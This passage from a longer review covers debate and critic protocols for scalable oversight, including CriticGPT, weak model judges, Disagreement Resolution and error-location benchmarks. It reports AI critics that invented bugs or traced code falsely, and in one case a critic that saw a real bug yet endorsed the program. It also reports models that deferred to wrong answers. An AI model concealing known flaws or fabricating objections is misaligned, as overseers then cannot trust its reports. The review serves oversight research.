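The critiques could also have led people to accept faults that were not there. To check, the writers of the misleading summaries marked which of the reviewers' critiques were valid. The share was nearly the same in both groups, 71% with the model's help and 73% without. But reviewers with help submitted more critiques per summary. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. In a debate where one accepted charge is enough to reject an answer, those extra invalid critiques could lead judges to reject sound answers.

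The experiment did not measure whether reviewers reached the right verdict. Reviewers rated the model's summaries lower with help (an average of 4.9 out of 7) than without it (5.6), but a lower rating is an improvement only if the summary deserved it. Of the criticisms reviewers made, minor ones increased the most with help. Saunders and colleagues had first tried asking people to compare answers, which is closer to giving a verdict, but found that task harder to work with.

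They also compared how well their models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well the models could say what the flaw was. They found no clear sign that this gap narrowed as models grew, and concluded that even the large models might have relevant knowledge they did not put into their critiques. The models date from 2022, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. Wherever such a gap exists, requiring critics to name a specific error would stop a critic from reporting a correct suspicion that it cannot explain.

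### Comments attached to lines of code

The critiques in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) came closer to naming specific errors. OpenAI researchers trained a critic called CriticGPT to review ChatGPT's answers, most of which were programs. Each critique quoted passages from the answer, with a comment under each explaining what was wrong there. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a permitted folder, and its program checked whether the file's path began with the folder's name. CriticGPT quoted that check and explained that a user could get around it by giving another folder a similar name.

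The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into working answers and describe each one, so that the location of each error was known. The contractors could test their bugs against a critic and were asked to make sure it missed each bug at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the altered programs. They could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

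CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more real problems but were also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints. They dealt with this by making the trade-off adjustable. The system generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and gave each a score:

score = predicted quality + bonus × number of quoted passages

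The predicted quality came from a model trained on contractors' ratings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a critique with two comments has a predicted quality of 1.0 and one with six comments has 0.6. With a bonus of 0.05 per comment, the short critique scores higher, at 1.1 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.2, the long one scores higher, at 1.8 to 1.4. Raising the bonus therefore favours thoroughness over precision. The standard setting produced about four comments per answer.

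The best setting for the bonus depends on who reads the critique. A programmer who can run the code wastes a few minutes on each invented bug, but a judge who cannot check the critic's claims may reject a correct program because of one. How often critics invent errors also depends on the task. In a 2026 study of critics for model judges, Elasky and colleagues found fabricated objections at rates of 0.8–1.7% on the ARC benchmark and 3.0–10.7% on programming-contest problems.

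The ratings of CriticGPT's critiques are weaker evidence of how well an ordinary judge would rule on them. The contractors who rated critiques of known bugs had a description of the bug, and they agreed with one another more often when they had it. McAleese and colleagues chose to insert bugs partly because they expected contractors to struggle to verify free-form critiques that made obscure claims. A judge in a debate would have to decide whether a claimed error was real without such a description.

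Another part of the study came closer to that situation. Contractors began with CriticGPT's comments already filled in, and could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. They often deleted some of the comments and less often added new ones. The resulting critiques included about as many real bugs as CriticGPT's alone and fewer invented ones, so the contractors must have removed some false claims while keeping most of the true ones. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people can judge specific claims of error, and it comes from experienced programmers who could run the code to check them.

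## What experiments with model judges show

With a model as judge, researchers can run hundreds of debates on problems with known answers and see how changing the rules affects the verdicts. The two studies from 2026 most relevant to error-naming show when a critic helps a weak judge and how such a judge responds to a specific objection. Neither study compares naming a specific error with free-form rebuttal.

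Earlier results depended heavily on what the judge could see. Khan and colleagues found clear gains from debate when the judge could not read the story. Later in 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Zachary Kenton and others, extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. Elasky and colleagues summarise its results as showing that debate had little or no advantage over consultancy when the judge could see the whole problem. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, add that debate could do worse than asking the judge to answer alone.

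### Five pairings of strong and weak models

In Elasky and colleagues' proposer-critic debates, the critic could agree or disagree with the solution, and it recorded an opening assessment before the speeches began. The debaters then spoke simultaneously in each of two rounds, so neither could answer the other's points until the next round. Neither could change position. Each judge was a weaker model from the same family as the debaters.

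The instructions for the programming tasks described the exercise as a collaborative review that both sides could win, so these critics had less reason to attack than critics in an adversarial debate.

The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The table compares debate with open consultancy, which has no critic.

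| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Macro-F1 is a score that penalises a judge for always giving the same verdict. Let *a* be the number of right answers the judge accepts, *r* the number of wrong answers it rejects, and *e* its total number of errors. Then:

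macro-F1 = ½ × [2*a* / (2*a* + *e*) + 2*r* / (2*r* + *e*)]

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 41% because it never rejects a wrong answer. A judge that accepts 60 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones is 75% accurate, and its macro-F1 is 69%. Gains in macro-F1 can therefore be much larger than gains in accuracy. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's error rate fell by about 7 to 11 percentage points.

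Most of that improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. For example, when the Gemini judge saw only the answer, it wrongly accepted 13.3% of all the answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%. After hearing the proposer's defence, it wrongly rejected only 0.8% but wrongly accepted 18.3%. After a debate, it wrongly rejected none and wrongly accepted 8.3%. The proposer's explanation helped the judge recognise correct answers but also made wrong ones more convincing, and the critic largely removed this second effect.

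### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairings to two conditions. The critic has to tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the answer, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of repeating it.

Claude Opus read transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the program on an input. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges checked in 88–100% of these verdicts after consultancy and 91–100% after debate. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's fell from 67% to 53%. Both rates fell further, to 16% and 25%, when the judge saw only the critic's opening assessment. With a critic in the transcript, these two judges tended to summarise the discussion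 instead of testing the program.

No person has yet checked a sample of Claude's labels, so the exact rates are uncertain. Also, neither condition held in either of the two unsuccessful pairings. Five pairings are too few to show whether a judge that checks carefully could benefit from a critic no better than itself, or whether a judge that doesn't check carefully could benefit from a much better critic.

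The error rates below suggest that a lazy judge might do quite well. The fourth column gives the critic's own error rate, counting "agree" as a vote that the answer is right and "disagree" as a vote that it is wrong. The question sets differ slightly between columns.

| Judge | Errors with the answer only | Errors after consultancy | Critic's own errors | Errors after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
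| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 19.5% | 10.7% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 19.2% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 30.3% | 21.9% | 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 16.7% | 18.1% | 20.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 23.6% | 23.7% | 22.4% |

In the first three rows, a judge that copied the critic's vote and ignored its reasons would have got most of the benefit of debate. The Qwen3.5-35B judge would have done slightly better that way. Claude's labels suggest that these judges did check, but the error rates alone cannot show that checking produced the gain. None of the four formats that Elasky and colleagues compared gave the judge an "I disagree" without reasons, which would be needed to measure what the reasons contributed.

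This limits what the results imply about charges. In the earlier model of the judge's accuracy, the critic attacked every argument, so the judge learned nothing from the fact that it attacked and had to rely on checking the charge. When critics may agree, their choice of side gives the judge useful information. If training taught critics to attack everything, the judge would lose that information and have to rely on what it could check in the attack.

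Debate also helped less when the judge was stronger. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, and left the transcripts unchanged. Debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge scored much better after consultancy and about the same after debate, as one would expect if the critic mainly supplies an ability the judge lacks.

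### Why later speeches added nothing

A single critique worked as well as a full debate. On 94–99% of questions in the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening assessment gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate. For the Claude pairing, the shorter format cost about $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.55 for the full debate.

The critic usually gave its useful information at the start. Since neither side could change position, later speeches mostly defended what each had already said. In one grid puzzle, the critic objected that the proposer had put a 7 in a row where the correct value was 6. The proposer had written 6 and quoted the row again to prove it, but the critic repeated the objection. In the weakest pairing, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, with almost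 no effect on the error rate.

These speeches were free-form, whereas each round in the OpenAI team's protocol and the halving protocol narrows the dispute to a smaller claim. The result is therefore evidence against adding more free-form argument, but it doesn't show whether rounds that narrow the dispute would help. Elasky and colleagues also limit their conclusion to judging finished answers, since later speeches might still be useful in training.

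### A counterexample the judge tested, and one it ignored

The published transcripts show what can happen to a specific objection. In one programming problem, the task is to build a tree, a set of points branching out from a root, whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, because the root's subtree has three points and the other two have one each. For *n* points the minimum is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*.

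When the judge saw only the answer, it traced the examples in the problem statement and one other easy case, and accepted the program. After the debate, it worked out the true minimum and tried a case with three points and a requested total of 3. The program built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected it.

Elasky and colleagues present this as a critic's objection that worked, but the full transcript shows that the critic had agreed with the incorrect program. While preparing its first speech, it noticed that the program would accept a request for two points with a total of 2, which is impossible. It then reasoned that its instructions required it to keep defending its position, and in its speech it called the program fundamentally correct. Its scratch work remained in the transcript. The proposer's reply mentions the same input, and the judge probably also found the flaw in the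 scratch work. The objection was specific and easy to check, and it seems to have changed the verdict, but the ban on changing position had discouraged the critic from making it.

In a debate between gpt-oss models, the judge accepted a faulty program with 99% confidence even though the critic had openly objected to it. The critic said that for an input of zero the program printed 0 when the correct output was 1. The program actually printed 4, so the critic was wrong about the output but right that the program failed. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1, but the program had no such rule.

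That objection is nearly a complete charge, since it gives an input and the output the program should produce. Running the program once would have confirmed the failure and corrected the critic's mistake. A judge who can't run code, or doesn't trace it faithfully, can't reliably check even a good counterexample. Where a computer can run the test, developers could give the judge the result.

### Specific objections that are false

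Critics also made precise objections to correct answers. In one programming debate, the critic traced the program line by line but left out a step that reduces a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed to the missing step, but the critic repeated the trace. Among the wrongful objections to programs that Claude reviewed, 65–85% involved a false trace. Such objections were much rarer on the grid puzzles, perhaps because a false rule is hard to make plausible when several worked examples contradict it.

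Judges invented errors too. In programming tasks, the judge was instructed to call a program wrong only if it could give a concrete input on which the program failed, much like the rule that supporters of charges propose for critics. In one case, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them by claiming a bug that a line in the program explicitly prevents. It then produced two contradictory traces of the same example.

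Elasky and colleagues suspected that the instructions encouraged this. They removed the rule about failing inputs and three other passages, which told the judge to work through an example, to distrust the proposer's defence, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 after consultancy rose by about 8 points, while its score after debate hardly changed. Debate's gain for that pairing therefore fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller figure as more reliable. The gpt-oss judge did worse in every format without the four passages, partly because it more often failed to return its verdict in the required form.

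The experiment removed all four passages at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the rule about failing inputs. It does show that demanding concrete evidence may lead a weak model to make some up. Requiring critics to name a specific error would carry the same risk unless someone checks the evidence.

A charge of error can also be judged only against an agreed standard of correctness. Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, and found problems with the specification or the tests in 57% of them. One task asked for a series covering a range of days, including both ends, which gives ten entries for 1–10 January, but its test passed only programs that returned nine. A critic could truthfully say that a program failed this test and still be wrong to call the program incorrect. In trial debates on mathematics, the answer key covered only the final number. In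 one debate the critic approved a correct answer without verifying the step it depended on, and checking the answer against the key could not reveal that omission.

### Advice drawn from the transcripts

Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers reward critics more for "falsifiable checks", meaning claims that a test could show to be false, than for generic disagreement. For programs, that means a counterexample or an accurate trace. They also recommend asking critics which premise, if false, would change the verdict, and letting them agree when they find nothing wrong.

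This advice supports requiring critics to name a specific error, but it is an inference from reading transcripts. The critics could argue as they liked, and no group had to follow such a rule. Easier problems might have produced both clearer objections and better verdicts. In the published programming debate, the critic's opening assessment already listed test inputs with expected and actual outputs. Critics can be quite specific without a rule that requires it, which would make the rule's effect smaller.

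When judges wrongly accepted an answer to a grid puzzle, they had adopted the proposer's idea of the rule and checked the answer against it in 89–100% of cases. Elasky and colleagues say a useful critic can point to an inconsistency in the grid, which is a charge, or propose an alternative rule, which is a rival case. Proposing an alternative rule works here because the examples are short enough for the judge to test both rules against them. A protocol that only allowed critics to attack the proposer's individual steps would exclude alternative rules.

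### Letting the models settle the disagreement

Jiang and colleagues tested Disagreement Resolution, a procedure they adapted from human mediation. It is meant to isolate the crux, which is the exact premise or inference in dispute. Two models, called consultants, answer a multiple-choice question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists every conflict between the two, states which model has the stronger argument on each, and keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this until they agree or reach five turns, and then a weak judge gives the final answer.

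The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three sets of expert-level problems. Jiang and colleagues kept 620 questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was initially right. In the debate condition, the same consultants had to defend their first answers for five rounds. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| What the judge had | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
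|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average and did better in 10 of 12 combinations of consultants, judge and question set. However, debate was a weak baseline. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because one of the two answers was always right, and debate did worse than double consultancy, in which neither consultant responds to the other. Disagreement Resolution beat double consultancy by 5.1 points, but with GPT-4o and Claude it scored 2.8 points lower.

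The benefit of Disagreement Resolution over debate depended on the strength of the judge. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, added GPT-4 as a third judge, and ranked the judges on each question set by how well they did without help. Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Stronger judges got more out of debate, while accuracy after Disagreement Resolution depended mainly on the consultants.

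### Isolating the point or changing sides

Disagreement Resolution changes at least two things at once. It makes the models identify where they disagree, and it lets them give up an answer. Only the first resembles a requirement to name a specific error. Jiang and colleagues did not run the two extra conditions needed to separate these changes, one in which models list the conflicts but must keep their answers, and one in which they may change answers without listing anything.

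What they did record points towards changing sides as the more direct cause of the gain. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases with each pair. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it adopted their shared answer 605 times out of 607, and the consultants were still in dispute in only 12 cases. The judge's accuracy was therefore almost the same as the share of questions on which the consultants agreed on the right answer:

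accuracy ≈ share agreed and right + (share still disputed × chance that the judge picks correctly)

Only about 2% of cases were still in dispute, so a judge who never errs would be just one percentage point more accurate overall than one who tosses a coin. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about how well a weak judge rules on an isolated point, which is the ability that charges depend on.

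Listing the conflicts might still have helped the consultants find the truth. To check that the judge had not benefited only from one consultant being stronger, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions where each consultant was initially right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution won in 11 of 12 combinations and averaged about 59% accuracy, compared with 42% for debate. Always adopting one consultant's first answer would have given about 50%, so the exchange in Disagreement Resolution moved the models towards the right answer more often than away from it.

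Some of the movement looks like deference, though. When the two models disagreed, GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer on 86% of its turns, including 36% on which it gave up a right answer for a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude often ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The judges were right on about 38% of those questions, compared with 57% after double consultancy.

One published example shows that the isolated point may matter little. The puzzle is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and to say which intermediate result is correct. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the answer is 3/7. Claude answered 3/7, while GPT-4o answered 6 and relied on 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out one of the sevens. After reading each other's reasoning, the two models swapped answers, and on the next turn they swapped back. On the third turn GPT-4o moved to 3/7 again,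 while Claude kept 3/7 and made the decisive objection that GPT-4o's sum used only three of the four numbers. Both models wrote at the same time, so GPT-4o had changed its answer before it could read the objection.

In the ordinary debate on this puzzle, Claude had to keep arguing and made the same objection to the judge, who gave it as a main reason for choosing 3/7. Nobody made the objection in double consultancy, and the judge still chose 3/7 but called the matter debatable. The objection gave the judge a much better reason for the same verdict.

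Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason honestly, and they accept that a dishonest model would defeat both Disagreement Resolution and debate. This is a serious limit for oversight, because a weak judge who almost always adopts a consensus gives no protection when two models agree on a falsehood. The results also cover only questions on which one of the models' two initial answers was right. In practice a judge would not know whether either answer was right, and both might be wrong.

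The tree-building debate still gives a reason to let critics change position. The critic found a real error but argued that it wasn't an error because it had already endorsed the program. A protocol could let a critic withdraw its first assessment and report the error, without asking the two models to reach a consensus.

### Fallacies named for a model judge

These experiments do not show whether naming a fallacy protects a model judge. Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues planted fallacies for a critic to identify. Liu and colleagues planted fallacies in their debates, but no opponent named them, and model judges served only to screen the debates.

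The transcripts suggest that a label alone would do little. The gpt-oss judge dismissed a counterexample that it could have checked by reading a few lines of code, and "this is a false dilemma" gives a judge even less to check. The objection in the number puzzle had no technical name, but it identified the sum, the rule that the sum broke and the number that the sum left out. A critic who alleges a false dilemma could be just as specific by stating the third option that the proposer ignored.

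## How well people and models locate errors in long reasoning

A rule that critics must name an error can help only when they find one. In the earlier model of the judge's accuracy, *f* was the share of bad arguments in which the critic names the real error. Researchers measure something close to *f* using collections of reasoning in which people have marked the mistakes. On these collections, models are better at telling that an argument is wrong than at finding its first error.

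### Three tasks and their scores

A model can do three different things with a chain of reasoning that may contain a mistake:

- give a verdict on the whole chain;
- mark each step right or wrong;
- find the first error, or report that there is none.

In the calendar argument, the first error is in line 7, about leap years, and lines 8 and 10 are wrong because they rely on it. The table scores four imaginary critics on this argument and shows how far the scores can diverge.

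| Lines the critic marks wrong | Verdict | Lines marked correctly | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 10 | Right | 9 of 10 | Missed |
| 7 | Right | 8 of 10 | Found |
| 4 | Right | 6 of 10 | Missed |
| None | Wrong | 7 of 10 | Missed |

The critic with the best score on individual lines misses the first error. The critic that objects to line 4 gets the verdict right by luck and marks fewer lines correctly than the critic that finds no errors.

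A critic that misses the first error by one line can still succeed, depending on what it alleges. If it says that line 8 does not follow, the judge will dismiss the charge, because line 8 does follow from lines 6 and 7. But if it says that line 8 is false and produces a reliable calendar for 2100, the judge can uphold the charge. First-error scores may therefore understate how often a critic could make a useful charge. They are a better guide to performance in the halving protocol, where the critic has to steer the dispute to the exact step.

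The usual test of finding the first error is ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions. A model returns the number of the earliest wrong paragraph, or −1 if it finds no error. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains the scoring. Let *a* be the share of sound solutions that the model passes as sound, and *b* the share of flawed solutions in which it picks exactly the right paragraph. Then:

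F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A model that always answers −1, meaning "no error", gets an F1 of zero because it never finds the error in a flawed solution. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-32B passed 98.5% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 45.9% of the flawed ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two rates, is 62.6%, compared with a plain average of 72.2%.

Scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports first-error accuracy as a single percentage, which includes credit for every error-free example a model leaves unmarked. *GPRM* (2026) describes PRMBench, in which a model has to find the first wrong step and all later ones.

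### From BIG-Bench Mistake to ProcessBench

In 2024, Tyen and colleagues separated two abilities that earlier work on self-correction had mixed together, finding a mistake and fixing it. Their test set is BIG-Bench Mistake. According to the summary in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), models could not find their mistakes effectively but could fix them when told where they were. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) prints a version of the BIG-Bench Mistake task in which the model must return the number of the wrong step without solving the problem itself. A critic in a debate is allowed to solve the problem and compare the proposer's steps with its own solution.

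ProcessBench followed in 2025, with about 3,400 cases in which experts had marked the earliest error. The problems range from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH). A model could in theory score well by learning where errors tend to occur, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested how well guessing by position would work. It gave two small models 200 flawed solutions from each problem set and asked them to identify the first wrong step.

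| Problem set | Best guess by position | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.3% | 52.0% | 48.5% |
| MATH | 18.9% | 38.0% | 33.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 22.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |

Both models have some skill at locating errors, but on the hardest problems they beat guessing by only about ten percentage points. This matters for debate because judges most need a critic's help on the hardest problems.

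Larger models do much better on the easy problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that DeepSeek-V3.2, reading each solution once, found the first error in 80.7% of flawed GSM8K solutions. On medical reasoning with inserted errors, its rate fell to 44.9%, and it accepted only a third of the sound examples, so a critic like that would wrongly criticise most correct medical arguments.

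### Agents that use tools

AgentProcessBench extends the test to AI agents that search the web, run commands and talk to customers. Fan and colleagues collected 1,000 records of agents at work, containing 8,509 steps in total. Experts labelled each step +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was harmless but achieved little, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful.

The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its thinking mode, agreed with the experts' labels on 81.6% of steps but matched their first error in only 65.8% of records. GPT-5.2-Chat scored 74.8% and 61.1% on the same measures. Without thinking, the Gemini model had its widest gap on BFCL, a set of tasks that involve calling software functions, where it labelled 77.6% of steps correctly but matched the first error in 40.8% of records.

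Fan and colleagues say that first-error scores are consistently lower than step scores, but in their results Llama-3.2-3B scored 37.5% on first errors and 35.3% on steps. This may be because models get credit for leaving error-free records unmarked, and a model that rarely reports errors can get that credit even if it can't locate them.

The models were also biased towards calling steps correct. A critic rewarded for attacking would be expected to have the opposite bias, so these scores don't show how often it would report an error that isn't there.

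### Proofs at university level

The most demanding recent test, *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses complete proofs. Experts with PhD-level training examined 888 proofs written by language models, on problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying examinations and similar sources. They judged whether each proof was valid and marked the step where each invalid proof went wrong. Models then reviewed the same proofs.

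Kong and colleagues scored the reviews in two ways. The simple score counts a rejection of an invalid proof as correct whatever reason the model gives. The stricter score also compares the model's explanation, and the errors it points to, with the experts' notes. Another model made this comparison, and its assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a matching explanation |
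|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections failed the stricter test. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer invalid proofs, but only about 8% of its correct rejections failed that test. Apparently, one model can catch more invalid proofs than another and still misplace the fault more often in the proofs it correctly rejects.

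The last column is the closest available estimate of *f* for hard reasoning. If *f* is 55% and the judge rules correctly on 90% of charges, the earlier formula gives an accuracy of 72%, less than the 75% assumed for free-form debate in the earlier comparison.

The 55% may be a low estimate. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a reviewing model had given inconsistent verdicts, so the collection is harder than a random sample. The models were also allowed to accept a proof, whereas a critic required to name an error would keep looking and sometimes find it. Models released since July 2026 may also do better.

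GPT-5.5 made mistakes as a reviewer that would cause trouble in a debate. In one set of reviews, it rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 cases it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission or unusual notation as a serious error. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, about two-thirds contained faulty reasoning and a fifth had structural faults such as an incomplete argument. Kong and colleagues think models struggle with faults that require looking at the argument as a whole. These faults are also the hardest for a critic to attribute to a single step.

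These results suggest that a copy of the proposer may not be as good at criticising proofs as it is at writing them. Across 11 models, those that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 on the 31 problems used for both tasks. But GPT-5.5 made few reasoning and structural errors in its own proofs and still overlooked many such errors in other models' proofs.

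### Research proofs and scientific papers

Tests on research mathematics are smaller. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) assembled 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results, each refereed by two or three mathematicians. Thirteen were flawed, with 24 distinct errors in total, or nearly two per flawed proof. A critic who needs only one real error therefore often has more than one to find. The collection excludes one AI system because its proofs had too many errors each, which removes some of the proofs where an error is easiest to find.

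*SnapJudge* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on proofs from papers withdrawn from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The model scored the worst fault in each proof from 0 to 10. The average was 7.1 for 17 proofs in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw and 4.2 for 13 they had described as correct. If one proof is drawn from each group, the flawed one gets the higher score 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures measure detection rather than localisation, because a high score could rest on a different fault from the one the reviewers found.

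A capable model's reports of errors in proofs can be quite reliable. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two of the authors checked 29 errors that Claude Opus had reported in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. In the other three cases, Opus had compared the proof with a longer published version and wrongly concluded that the proof was missing a case. This check provides little information about the errors that Opus failed to report, so the 90% confirmation rate is compatible with a low *f*.

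Errors in scientific papers are harder to collect, because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in a real paper. For *FLAWS* (2025), researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 insert errors into papers and then filtered the results. One filter removed nearly all the errors concerning implementation, so the remaining errors are not representative even of those the models inserted. A planted error may also be easier or harder to find than one a researcher made by accident.

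None of these collections includes arguments that a proposer deliberately obfuscated to defeat critics. Critics may therefore do worse in a debate than their results on ordinary mistakes suggest.

### The origin and the symptom

Locating the first error is hard partly because mistakes spread to later steps. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a correct opening passage for a competition problem and let them continue. In a second version, they changed the answer in that passage by 1 or by 10. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time after the correct opening and 28.5% after the altered one. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

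A reader may notice such a mistake only when it causes a visible conflict. Suppose someone working through the calendar argument believes that every fourth year is a leap year. Lines 7 to 10 all look fine to them. If an eleventh line then compared the result with a printed calendar, the conflict would appear there, and a careless critic would attack line 11 instead of line 7, where the error originated.

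Wang and colleagues describe this problem using two checks. The incoming check is whether a step follows from the problem and the steps before it, and the outgoing check is whether the step is a sound basis for the next one. A reviewer who reads forwards uses only the incoming check and stops at the first step that fails it. Wang and colleagues prove that this is not always enough, because two chains can have identical results on every incoming check but first fail the outgoing check at different steps.

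Their method, called PRO, requires no training and works in three stages:

1. A model applies both checks to each step.
2. Where a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, the model breaks that step and the next into smaller pieces and looks again.
3. The model lists up to five possible origins, rewrites each one, and sees whether the conflict disappears. It then picks the step that best explains the conflict.

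PRO helped most on medical reasoning, where a statement can be plausible on its own but belong to a mistaken diagnosis. With Qwen2.5-32B, first-error accuracy on flawed medical examples rose from 17.8% with a single reading to 40.0% with PRO, but the share of sound examples that passed fell from 98.7% to 71.1%. A critic using PRO would find more real errors but also raise many more false alarms.

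On GSM8K, PRO found 68.1% of first errors with the same model, the same share as GoV, an earlier method that checks only forwards. PRO's three stages seem to depend on one another. Accuracy was 44.9% without the final comparison of possible origins and 50.7% without the smaller pieces, both lower than the 56.3% for a version with none of the additions. There is good reason to distinguish origins from symptoms, but less evidence that a model can do it reliably by using PRO.

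False alarms can spread in the same way as errors. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that marks mistakes in a model's reasoning and then marks the later steps that depend on them. In one example, the model correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers (4 + 5 + 6 = 21 − 6). The tool looked up a similar but different claim, treated it as a refutation, and flagged 18 steps in a row. A judge who saw 18 alleged errors might think the case against the argument was strong, even though all 18 depended on one mistaken charge.

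### Abandoned attempts and harmless slips

Long reasoning also contains mistakes that do not affect the answer. Models often try one approach, write "Alternatively", and start another. If the abandoned approach contains an arithmetic slip, that slip is the earliest wrong step. A critic who names it is correct, but the slip should not change the verdict.

Abandoned attempts can still be harmful. Liao and colleagues used the word "Alternatively" to divide reasoning into attempts, and found that final accuracy was 40 percentage points lower on average when the first attempt pointed to a wrong answer. To know whether an early error matters, a critic has to work out whether the later reasoning relies on it.

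DeltaBench (He and colleagues, 2025) tests error-finding on long chains of thought. Wang and colleagues cite it and ProcessBench as evidence that the task is difficult even for strong models.

Benchmark designers have to decide which steps count as errors. AgentProcessBench gives −1 to an agent's mistake and to every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Exploratory steps get 0. These neutral steps were the hardest for models to label, and models often labelled them correct, perhaps because nobody can tell whether a search was useful until its results are used.

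Kong and colleagues rejected first-error labels for their proofs because model-written proofs often contain a minor slip before the error that invalidates them. Their experts marked recoverable errors, which a small correction would fix, separately from the first fatal error. A debate protocol could use the same distinction by requiring critics to name the first fatal error instead of the first error. A critic would then not have to choose between reporting a misprint and silently conceding it, but the judge would also have to decide whether the error was fatal.

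### How often people agree

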